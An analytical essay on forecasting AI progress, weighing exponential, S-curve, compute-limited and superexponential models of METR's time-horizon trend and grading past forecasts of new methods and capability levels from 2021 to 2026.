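Pretraining seemed to stall at OpenAI for a time. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, o1, o3 and GPT-5 all used GPT-4o as their base model, so 18 months of gains came from later training alone. On the original scale used by Ho and colleagues, o1 scores 0.51 above GPT-4o, o3 0.23 above o1, and GPT-5 0.14 above o3. The gains shrank even though o3 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1. Ho and Berg thought o3 might have been based on the newer GPT-4.1 instead, in which case some of its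 gain came from a better base.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* gives a practical reason for the pause. OpenAI could improve a smaller model quickly with more reinforcement learning, while a new pretraining run would have taken months. Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, and it did. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained the model in its largest run so far, on more than 100,000 chips. Earlier, in April 2026, OpenAI president Greg Brockman described GPT-5.5 as a new base model, in remarks quoted on the web page *GPT 6*.

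The companies' own loss figures are more direct evidence. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its base models from GPT-3.5 onwards. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) points out that the loss on code excluded from the training data has kept falling, up to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own loss curve on 4 December, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows that it also falls over time. Loss is a useful check because it describes the model before reinforcement learning begins, so better reasoning training cannot lower it directly. However, text written by reasoning models may have improved the training data.

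The falling loss shows that pretraining is still improving, but not that the improvement comes from more compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of the public methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data improved scores by the same amount as a 12-fold increase in compute, and better model designs by the same amount as a 3.7-fold increase. If the two gains multiply, together they match a 44-fold increase over six years, or just under a doubling each year.

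Those experiments used at most 10^19 operations, about a millionth of the 10^25 that Ord gives for a frontier run. Some techniques help more at larger scales. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a common design in which only part of the network processes each token. The design might have the same effect as 1.1 times the compute in a run of 10^20 operations, but 4 times the compute in a run of 10^25. The gains at the frontier could therefore be larger than Patel and Han's figures, especially the gains from model design.

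Pretraining may also have a lot of room to become more efficient. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. The comparison uses loss on several kinds of text, and the reduction in compute ranged from 45-fold on research papers to 127-fold on mathematical reasoning. These results are weaker evidence of how well the finished model would perform as an agent.

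A better base model also makes reinforcement learning more productive. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lowering Cursor's pretraining loss improved the results of the reinforcement learning that followed. One reason may be that a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. If a base model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem, a batch of 16 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of including a success. If better pretraining raises the chance per attempt to 5%, the batch's chance rises to 56%, so the model can start to learn from problems that used to be too hard.

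OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Even with full access to the company's records, the answer would depend on the order in which the contributions were counted. Suppose an old base model scores 20% on a test and a new one scores 30%, and reinforcement learning raises those scores to 50% and 75%. Pretraining added 10 points if it is counted first (20% to 30%) and 25 if it is counted last (50% to 75%).

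## Whether progress follows one exponential or a series of S-shaped curves

AI companies have changed their main source of gains more than once since 2019, and the time horizon has kept rising. Forecasters can explain this in three ways. The horizon may follow a steady exponential because companies find a new method whenever an old one runs out. Each method may instead follow its own S-shaped curve, in which case progress will level off unless a new method arrives in time. Or growth in computing power may drive all the progress, including the discovery of new methods, and the horizon will then grow more slowly when computing power does. All three explanations roughly fit the record up to 2025, but they lead to very different forecasts.

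### The record as a single exponential

In its original 2025 paper, METR fitted several curves to the time horizons of models released between early 2019 and March 2025. It reports that an exponential, with an R² of 0.98, fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. But the horizons covered more than ten doublings, so even a fit this close misses a typical model by about half a doubling. Errors of that size could hide a mild bend in the trend.

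The expansion of reinforcement learning is some evidence that a new method can continue an exponential trend without changing it much. ryan_greenblatt had thought that much more reinforcement learning might bring the time horizon to 8 hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. By then companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, without any very large jumps in progress.

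But growth has been faster since 2023, with a doubling time of 131 days, a third shorter than the 196 days for the whole record. METR (2026) also notes that a straight line fits the whole record slightly less well with Time Horizon 1.1 than with the original suite. A steady exponential is therefore only an approximation, and the faster recent growth might be either a lasting new rate or the steep middle of an S-curve.

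### How S-curves add up to a straight line

The gains from different methods usually multiply. If better pretraining makes the horizon 8 times as long and reasoning training multiplies that by 4, the horizon becomes 32 times as long. The first gain is 3 doublings and the second is 2, for a total of 5, so the gains add up on a logarithmic chart.

Suppose that a new method arrives every two years, and that each one eventually adds 6 doublings, a 64-fold increase. By time t, in years, a method whose midpoint is at time m has added this many doublings:

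6 / (1 + e^(−2(t − m)))

A method delivers about three quarters of its gain in the two years around its midpoint. The table below shows the doublings gained in each year. Methods A, B and C reach their midpoints at the end of years 2, 4 and 6, and other methods come before and after them at the same two-year spacing.

| Year | A and earlier methods | B | C and later methods | Total | Total if C and later methods come a year late | Total if C and later methods never come |
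|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.0 |

When every method arrives on time, the horizon doubles three times a year. The pace varies by up to 14% within each year, far too little for METR to detect. A forecaster who saw only the total would draw a straight line through it, although every method in the example stops producing gains within a few years.

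If C and its successors come a year late, growth drops to 1.2 doublings in year 6, so the doubling time rises from four months to nearly ten. Growth then recovers, but the horizon stays a year behind its old path. Forecasters would not see the problem immediately, because at the end of year 5 the horizon is only about 0.6 of a doubling short, which is within METR's usual error for a single model. By the end of year 6 it is 2.4 doublings short. If C never comes, growth has almost stopped by year 7.

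The line is straight only because the example assumes that methods arrive regularly and that each adds as many doublings as the last. Anyone who extends the time-horizon trend makes a similar assumption, unless they have reason to think current methods will keep working.

### Base models and reasoning as two curves

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) applies this idea to METR's data on 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an OpenAI coding model released in November 2025. It first fits a single S-curve to the models' horizons. The curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, falls on 6 June 2025.

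That curve was already out of date when the paper appeared in February 2026. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. According to figures posted by tdo, o3 and Grok 4, released shortly before and after that point, had horizons of 92 and 110 minutes, so the ceiling must have been around 200 minutes. But in December 2025 METR published a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, a model just too recent to be in the paper's data.

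Ge and colleagues' main model is more interesting, because it separates reasoning from everything else:

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

Here h is the horizon of a model released on date d. The function b is base capability, which comes from pretraining and any later training other than reasoning. The function r is reasoning, and is zero for models that do not use it. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of each contribution. If γ₂ × r rises from 0 to 3 while b stays the same, the horizon quadruples.

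Ge and colleagues tried three shapes, which they call link functions, for how b and r change over time, because the data don't determine the shape. An exponential link keeps growing at the same rate, a sigmoid (S-shaped) link eventually levels off, and a spline link joins several polynomial pieces into a flexible curve. For each link, they chose the constants that made METR's recorded successes and failures most likely, then compared the predicted horizons with METR's own estimates. The last column below gives the root mean squared error, which is in minutes if the paper uses METR's usual units.

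| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Two-part model, sigmoid link | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| Two-part model, spline link | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Two-part model, exponential link | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Single S-curve | 27.37 | 5 minutes |

The sigmoid link did best of the three. It put the inflection point for base capability at 21 November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview came out, and for reasoning at 6 June 2026. On this account, base models began to level off just as reasoning took over, and reasoning would soon do the same.

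The table is weak evidence for that account. METR's exponential is a special case of the two-part model with an exponential link, since the two match when γ₂ is close to zero. If Ge and colleagues had fitted both curves to the same target, the more flexible two-part model could not have done worse, but its typical error is about three times as large. Much of the difference in the table must therefore come from how the curves were fitted, not their shapes. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part model to predict successes and failures.

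Scoring the curves in minutes also gives the newest models nearly all the influence on the result. An error of 20% on GPT-5's 137 minutes adds about 750 to the sum of squared errors, while overestimating GPT-2's 2.4 seconds tenfold adds 0.13. A curve can therefore score very well by following the last year closely, even if it is badly wrong about the five years before. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair, and that they tested every curve on the data they had used to fit it.

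They also prove that the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially until the first inflection point, grows more slowly after each one, and levels off after the last. With three methods, the growth rate falls in steps from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0. Growth is fastest at the start because the theorem treats every method as growing from the beginning, even before it is invented. The measured pace rose in 2024, so this simplified version does not match the record. The fitted model avoids this problem because reasoning has no effect in it until reasoning models appear.

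### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

METR rejects S-curves for its data because it has seen no sign of the exponential slowing down and because any ceiling it estimated would be unreliable. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings.

A short calculation shows how serious the second problem is. If an exponential gives a horizon of E, an S-curve with the same early growth and a ceiling of L gives E / (1 + E/L). When the exponential gives 5 hours, the S-curve gives 4 hours 57 minutes with a ceiling of 500 hours, 4 hours 33 minutes with a ceiling of 50 hours, and 3 hours 20 minutes with a ceiling of 10 hours. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 2 hours 50 minutes to more than 12 hours, which includes all of these values. Results from several models narrow the possibilities, but only a few models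 set a record each year.

The same uncertainty weakens METR's first argument, because data this noisy could also hide a slowdown that had already begun. In response, Ge and colleagues accept that continued exponential growth is plausible, but say that the data alone cannot rule out either possibility. In their view, the forecast depends on whether researchers will find another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

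### Testing the forecasts after July 2026

The two-part model and METR's exponential give similar forecasts until about 3 July 2026. After that, METR's curve keeps climbing while the two-part model's levels off. Later measurements can therefore help to choose between them, although METR changed its tasks twice after collecting the data that Ge and colleagues used.

Starting from GPT-5's original horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, a doubling time of 196 days gives about 7 hours in June 2026. In the two-part model, reasoning would be halfway to its ceiling on 6 June, so its contribution could at most double. Base capability would be more than halfway to its ceiling, so its contribution would less than double. Together they could raise the horizon at most fourfold, to about 28 hours. If base capability had nearly levelled off, the limit would be closer to 14 hours.

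By November, according to Faisal, models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person a working week (about 40 hours). That is above both limits, but the change of tasks could account for some of the gap. Time Horizon 1.1 alone raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%. If the limits rose by the same proportion, they would be about 22 and 43 hours, and the higher one would be just compatible with the new result. A consistent error in the human times, which ErnestScribbler considered, could shift the horizons further.

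The growth rate is a better test, since such an error leaves it unchanged. The reported doubling time on the newest suite is 3.6 months, with no sign that the trend has broken. That rate averages over models from before and after July, so it could hide a recent slowdown. However, between late April and mid-November, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which doesn't depend on METR's tasks, kept up with the trend for reasoning models.

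The levelling-off that Ge and colleagues projected has therefore not appeared, though a few months of data cannot rule out that it has begun slowly. Their view that base capability passed its inflection point in 2024 is hard to reconcile with the continuing fall in OpenAI's and Anthropic's pretraining loss. Each method could still follow its own S-curve, because renewed progress in pretraining could be another curve that their model left out. But this idea predicts very little unless someone states in advance how many curves there are, because forecasters could otherwise add one whenever growth continues.

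METR's older exponential was also too slow. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the rate from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026. The faster rate since 2023, a doubling every 131 days, did much better. Starting from GPT-5's revised horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes, it gives 40 hours in early November 2026. The closeness of the match is partly luck, because measurements of such long horizons are so uncertain.

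### If compute sets the pace

A slowdown could also come from a shortage of compute, even if researchers never run out of methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive a simple rule for this. They start with two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the first equation, Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used for training, and A is a multiplier for better algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. F is an unknown function that converts effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation describes how algorithms improve. E is the compute that companies use for experiments, λ measures how much running more experiments helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

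The growth rate of effective compute is the growth rate of C plus that of A. The growth rate of the horizon is this sum multiplied by ε, the percentage rise in the horizon for each 1% rise in effective compute.

Dividing both sides of the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If experiments grow quickly enough for the numerator to grow faster than the denominator, algorithms improve faster, which makes the denominator grow faster too. The growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E, when the numerator and denominator grow equally fast. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that most of this adjustment takes only months.

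If companies divide their compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, C and E grow at the same rate, g. The growth rate of the horizon is then:

ε × (1 + λ/β) × g

Between 2019 and 2025, both the horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates, which is possible only if ε was constant as well. The factor multiplying g is then a fixed number, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

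Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research compute from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and found that it had grown at almost the same rate as the time horizon, which doubled about every seven months, or 1.7 times a year. They estimated that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year, or 1.8 doublings. Effective compute therefore doubled about 3.5 times a year, and each doubling added about half a doubling to the horizon. If compute grew half as fast, algorithms would also improve half as fast, and the horizon would double every 14 months.

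That result depends on the assumption that compute for experiments, not researchers' work, limits progress in algorithms. If algorithms kept improving at their old rate despite the slowdown in compute, the horizon would double about every nine months instead of every 14. The assumption also rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms at an accelerating rate without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecasts would no longer apply if one began.

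They tested one part of the theory on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in training compute but use nearly the same algorithms. If ε is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families. Over about four orders of magnitude of compute, a single slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, and 95% after they adjusted for the larger models having too little training text for their size.

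This evidence is limited. The horizons for Qwen were inferred from other benchmarks, and the direct measurements of Llama were less careful than METR's usual ones. The line also flattened somewhat at the top, which would mean that extra compute helps larger models less. Whitfill and colleagues do not treat the test as decisive.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending up to 2030, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A 50% time horizon of one month then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than it would on the old trend.

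A slowdown delays harder milestones more, because more of the progress towards them comes after it begins. Suppose that the growth rate stays the same for three years and then halves. A milestone that was four years away arrives after five years, because the last year of progress takes two. A milestone that was eight years away arrives after 13, because the last five years of progress take ten.

These dates would come much earlier if the faster trend since 2023 continued. The 50% horizon would reach a working week in November 2026. It would then need 2.1 more doublings, at 3.6 months each, to reach a month of full-time work (about 167 hours) in about July 2027. That is before the slowdown begins, so the slowdown would not delay it. If the 80% horizon is as far behind the 50% horizon as it was for GPT-5, it would reach a month in spring 2028, around the time the slowdown begins. The theory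 would still matter for much longer tasks, such as projects that take a person several years.

The speed-up is also a problem for the theory, which assumes a constant growth rate for the horizon. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows tenfold a year. If the old relationship held, OpenAI's research compute would also have to grow tenfold a year, but the largest training runs were growing only about fourfold a year in 2025. The gain from reasoning training, which took little compute, could count as unusually fast progress in algorithms under the theory, but there is no way to predict from the theory when such a burst will come.

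### Growth that is faster than exponential

Progress might also be superexponential, with each doubling of the horizon taking less time than the one before. This could happen if AI systems make AI research faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

Even a small acceleration eventually has a large effect. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, ten doublings take about 23 months, instead of 36 at a constant pace. All future doublings together would take 3.6 / 0.1, or 36 months, at which point the formula gives an infinite horizon. No real system could follow the formula that far, but the example shows why forecasters who assume superexponential growth arrive at much earlier dates.

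One steep projection has failed so far. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI development published in 2025, included a superexponential line on which the 80% horizon reached 4 hours by the end of that year. In a reply to tdo, the reader β-redex pointed out that GPT-5's 80% horizon in August was only 25 minutes, so the horizon would have had to double more than three times in under five months. This is good evidence against that line, but a gentler acceleration is compatible with the same result.

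Statistical comparisons have not settled the matter either. In Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves, several accelerating ones did about as well as the two straight lines. None of the eight was S-shaped or allowed for a gradual slowdown, so the comparison does not test Ge and colleagues' theory.

The choice of scale can also make steady progress look uneven. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, which would have made the time horizon seem to accelerate and then slow down again even if ability had risen at a constant rate. A bend in the time horizon is therefore more convincing when another measure, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, also shows it.

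Another year of measurements should distinguish between some of these possibilities. The table below shows where a 40-hour horizon in November 2026 would be a year later.

| Assumption | Horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|
| S-curve now at its inflection point, with no new method | Under 80 hours |
| Return to a doubling time of 196 days | About 145 hours |
| Doubling time stays at 3.6 months | About 400 hours |
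| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | About 580 hours |

If METR's estimates are right to within a factor of two, they could distinguish the S-curve from continued doubling every 3.6 months, but not a constant doubling time from a slowly falling one, because the horizons projected for those two cases differ by a factor of only 1.4. The table has no separate row for the projected slowdown in compute because it starts later, so a forecast based on it would look like an ordinary exponential throughout 2027.

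## Whether past shifts in method, and the gains they brought, came when forecast

If every method stops producing gains after a few years, progress stays steady only if new methods arrive in time to replace old ones. The example of overlapping S-curves assumed a new method every two years. The dates of past shifts show how regularly new methods arrived, and old predictions show whether anyone forecast them.

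People can correctly forecast the method that will produce the next gains, such as training models to act as agents, and still be wrong about the capability level, meaning the score or time horizon that AI will reach by some date, whatever the technique. They can also be right about the level and wrong about the method.

### Dating the shifts

Five methods account for much of the change in language models since 2017: the transformer, large-scale pretraining, chatbots trained to follow instructions, reasoning models and agents. The transformer, the oldest of the five, is the network design used in nearly all language models. It lets the calculation for each token draw directly on every earlier token.

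A method's arrival can mean its first publication or its first wide use, which here means the release of the first product that brought it to many people.

| Method | First publication | First wide use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | June 2017, paper by Google researchers | October 2019, Google Search | 28 months |
| Large-scale pretraining | May 2020, GPT-3 | June 2022, GitHub Copilot | 25 months |
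| Instruction-tuned chatbot | January 2022, InstructGPT | November 2022, ChatGPT | 10 months |
| Agent | October 2022, ReAct | May 2025, Claude Code | 31 months |
| Reasoning model | September 2024, o1 | January 2025, DeepSeek's free app | 4 months |

GitHub Copilot suggests code while a programmer types. ReAct is a way of prompting a model to alternate between reasoning and actions such as web searches. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent.

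By publication date, the methods arrived 35, 20, 9 and 23 months apart, averaging 22. By date of wide use, they arrived 32, 5, 26 and 4 months apart, averaging 17. The averages are fairly close, but some individual gaps differ a lot. OpenAI described GPT-3 and InstructGPT 20 months apart, while the products that spread those methods came out within five months of each other. The order also changes, because researchers published working agents nearly two years before o1, but the public took up reasoning models first.

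Several of these dates are open to argument. Dating large-scale pretraining from OpenAI's first GPT model, in June 2018, changes the publication gaps from 35 and 20 months to 12 and 43. The date for the wide use of agents is the least certain. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, a study of whether companies will build software instead of buying it, date the era of coding agents from the preview of Claude Code on 24 February 2025. Willison (2026), in a comment on OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, calls 2026 the year that programming with agents really took off. Public code supports the later date. Malo and colleagues counted 16.5 million commits (saved changes to code) that credited an AI tool in September 2026, about 20 times as many as a year earlier. If wide use began in January 2026, the last gap is 12 months instead of 4, and the average gap is 19 months.

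### What four gaps can reveal

The transformer starts the clock, so the record by publication contains four arrivals in the nine and a half years to December 2026, or one every 2.4 years. To see how uncertain that rate is, suppose that new methods arrive at random at a constant average rate. If the expected number over the whole period is μ, the chance of exactly k arrivals is:

e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

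If the expected number of arrivals, μ, were 1.09, four or more would occur 2.5% of the time, and if it were 10.24, four or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. Dividing these two values by the four observed arrivals gives a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 2.6 times the estimated rate. The true average could be anywhere from one new method every 11 months to one every 8.7 years. At the estimated rate, the chance of at least one new method in the next 12 months is 34%, but across the interval it ranges from 11% to 66%.

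The real uncertainty is larger, because the calculation takes as given a list of methods that people drew up after seeing which ones mattered. A technique published last year may belong on that list, but nobody will know until it spreads. Spending on AI research has also grown enormously since 2017, so a constant rate is doubtful.

For the same reason, the lack of a new entry since o1 is not evidence that shifts are becoming rarer. At the estimated rate, there is a 39% chance of a gap of 27 months or more.

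The gaps between methods are evidence against a regular schedule of one every two years. In the S-curve example, a single method arriving a year late slowed growth sharply. The real gaps, measured by publication date, ranged from 9 to 35 months, so if the example described progress accurately, the time horizon should have paused now and then. It barely rose between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, during the long gap before o1. This one pause fits the theory, but it could also reflect noise in METR's data or the timing of a few releases.

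### A scenario from 2021

The dates of past shifts in method cannot give a timetable for future ones, but a forecaster might still work out what comes next from the technology itself. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo tried this in *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote a plausible account of 2022, treated it as fact when writing an account of 2023, and continued this way to 2026.

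| Year in the story | Kokotajlo's description | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn large models into chatbots that are fun but shallow | OpenAI released ChatGPT in November |
| 2024 | Models write notes to themselves but often lose the thread | o1 made long chains of thought useful in September |
| 2025 | Developers make models run longer instead of making them bigger, and train whole systems to act | Reasoning models improved quickly, and coding agents began to spread |
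| 2026 | AI assistants finally do serious economic work | Use of coding agents grew many times over |

Kokotajlo's forecast got the order right, and its dates were within about a year. He explained his reasoning to Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. A model that predicts text well can become a chatbot, a chatbot can work towards an answer step by step by writing text, and several such models can then check and direct one another. Each step depends on the one before, so the order is easier to foresee than the timing. Kokotajlo said he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

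Kokotajlo's story was wrong about how developers would build agents. He expected them to train language models on games, starting with Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, but they used problems in mathematics, programming and web research. An AI called Cicero did play Diplomacy well in late 2022, three years earlier than in the story, but it did not lead to useful assistants. The error matters for forecasts of capability. Training on code and mathematics is a large part of why agents improved fastest in those areas, while someone relying on the story would have expected good gaming companions.

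The timing of events outside the laboratory was harder to predict. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, whereas the story placed this in mid-2024. Kokotajlo also told Collier that the expected wave of AI propaganda had mostly not appeared and that new chip factories had taken longer than the story predicted.

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a reader on the forum LessWrong graded the story's predictions for 2022 through 2024 and judged 19 of 35 completely correct. The share fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. The technical predictions seemed more accurate than the social ones, and they tended to underestimate what AI could do.

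That is a good result for a story that its author expected to diverge from reality quickly. But the grader spent about an hour on it, went mostly by intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's co-author on *AI 2027*. The larger problem is that people still read and grade this essay because it aged well, and nobody has collected the scenarios from 2021 that did not. One success from an unknown number of attempts shows that such a forecast is possible, but it doesn't show that forecasters can usually make one.

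### From chatbots to agents

Two forecasts from the summer of 2024 predicted that agents would follow chatbots. In June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay arguing that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) was "strikingly plausible" by 2027. Aschenbrenner (2024) assumed that training compute and the efficiency of algorithms would each grow by half an order of magnitude a year. Together they multiply effective compute by ten each year, the same rate that Genewein and colleagues use. The essay adds gains from "unhobbling", which means removing limits that stop a model from using abilities it already has. The main example is the change from chatbot to agent.

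Aschenbrenner's argument combines a trend with a forecast of method. Its headline calculation gives yearly rates for compute and algorithms, but none for the change from chatbot to agent. According to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he expected AI to look more like an agent or a coworker than a chatbot by 2027. Coding agents met that description well before the deadline. The test was not very demanding, however, because any arrival before the deadline would count as a success, and researchers had been publishing work on agents since before ReAct. His forecast of general intelligence was much bolder, and its deadline has not yet passed.

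In July 2024, OpenAI told its staff about a five-level scale. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the levels as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators (AI that can aid in invention) and organizations (AI that can do the work of a whole organization). A company spokesperson described the same steps to Fortune (2024). The scale had no public dates, so only the order of its levels can be checked against what happened.

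OpenAI announced o1 two months later, but the second level was more a description of work in progress than a prediction. Quartz reported that OpenAI placed itself on the first level and close to the second, and that its leaders had shown staff a research project in which GPT-4 displayed human-like reasoning.

Whether the next two levels came in the order OpenAI listed depends on how strictly one reads their definitions. OpenAI defined agents as systems that can act for several days on a user's behalf, and innovators as systems that can help with inventions. Genewein and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which AI found faster ways to multiply matrices and improved the design of chip circuits. In the same year, the longest time horizon METR measured was about five hours of human work. A time horizon doesn't measure how long an AI can run, but these results suggest that AI was helping to invent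 things before agents could be trusted with days of work. OpenAI's order holds under a looser definition of an agent, and the scale is hard to prove wrong because it has no dates or precise tests.

### Whether 2025 was the year of agents

In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. *AI 2027*, published that April, gave a more specific forecast. Personal assistants that could order food or add up expenses would struggle to attract many users, while more specialised coding and research agents would begin to change those professions. The agents would be unreliable, and the best would cost hundreds of dollars a month.

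In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged most of this correct. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and showed it booking a trip, but few people adopted it. Claude Code did much better. By September, Anthropic reported that Claude Code was earning at a rate of over $500 million a year and that its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. The scenario had also described people instructing agents through workplace chat programs, but Lifland and Kokotajlo found little sign of this.

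These forecasts covered only a few months and were graded by the people who made them, and early versions of both kinds of agent already existed when *AI 2027* appeared. The forecasts still made a useful distinction, since a general claim that agents would arrive in 2025 would have been right for some programmers and wrong for nearly everyone else. Even at OpenAI, the typical researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026, and a forecast of wide use in 2025 would have been about a year too early.

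### The automated research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman predicted an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had met the first target. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

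Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and judged the result. The announcement gives no threshold for success. "Under human direction" also allows for a lot of human involvement, since people stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

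Outside tests support part of the claim: GPT-6 Astra had a 50% time horizon of about a working week on METR's tasks, but neither it nor its successor met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on any task. OpenAI probably had a system by September that could do some well-defined tasks of several days. Whether that system counts as an intern depends on how much help an intern is allowed.

OpenAI's target also differs from an outsider's forecast because OpenAI could assign people and computing power to reach it and could decide when to declare success. Meeting the target on time is therefore better evidence that OpenAI can plan its own work a year ahead than that anyone can predict the field's progress.

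### Forecasts of capability levels

Forecasts of levels are easier to check because someone other than the forecaster usually publishes the result. The best-documented are forecasts of METR's 50% time horizon.

ryan_greenblatt, the forum name of Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt, lowered expectations when GPT-5 fell far short of the 8-hour horizon that had seemed possible by August 2025. The horizon had been doubling every 135 days that year, but Greenblatt thought that the release of o3 might have caused a one-off jump and forecast a doubling every 170 days for the next two years. Greenblatt also cut the probability of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%.

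Starting from METR's revised figure for GPT-5, a doubling time of 170 days gives a time horizon of about 24 hours by late November 2026, well short of the roughly 40 hours that METR's new suite suggests. Keeping the doubling time at 135 days would have given about 40 hours, so expecting a slowdown probably made the forecast worse. Greenblatt later raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 to a little under 30% in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.

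Cotra similarly raised a forecast within a few weeks. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, and in early March Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. No measurement had yet passed 24 hours, but ten months of progress remained, and Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours.

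That guess now looks too high. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, 40 hours in late November becomes about 52 hours at the end of December. This is roughly midway between the two forecasts on a logarithmic scale. A new record in the last weeks of the year could still change this.

Malo and colleagues tested a simple trend instead of a person's judgement. They fitted it to the time horizons of the leading models released before the Claude Code preview in February 2025, then compared it with the eight leading models that METR measured afterwards. All eight had longer horizons than the trend predicted, by a median factor of 3.6.

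| Forecast | Predicted horizon | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's fast case for August 2025 | 8 hours | 2 hours 17 minutes | 1.8 doublings too high |
| Greenblatt in August 2025, for November 2026 | About 24 hours | About 40 hours | 0.7 too low |
| Cotra in January 2026, for the end of the year | 24 hours | About 52 hours at the current pace | 1.1 too low |
| Cotra in March 2026, for the end of the year | Over 100 hours | About 52 hours at the current pace | At least 0.9 too high |
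| Trend up to February 2025, for eight later models | Varies by model | 3.6 times the prediction, at the median | 1.8 too low |

At the current rate, these errors amount to 2.5 to 6.5 months of progress. Each forecaster overreacted to the latest release, Greenblatt to a disappointing model and Cotra to an impressive one, so their errors did not lean consistently in one direction.

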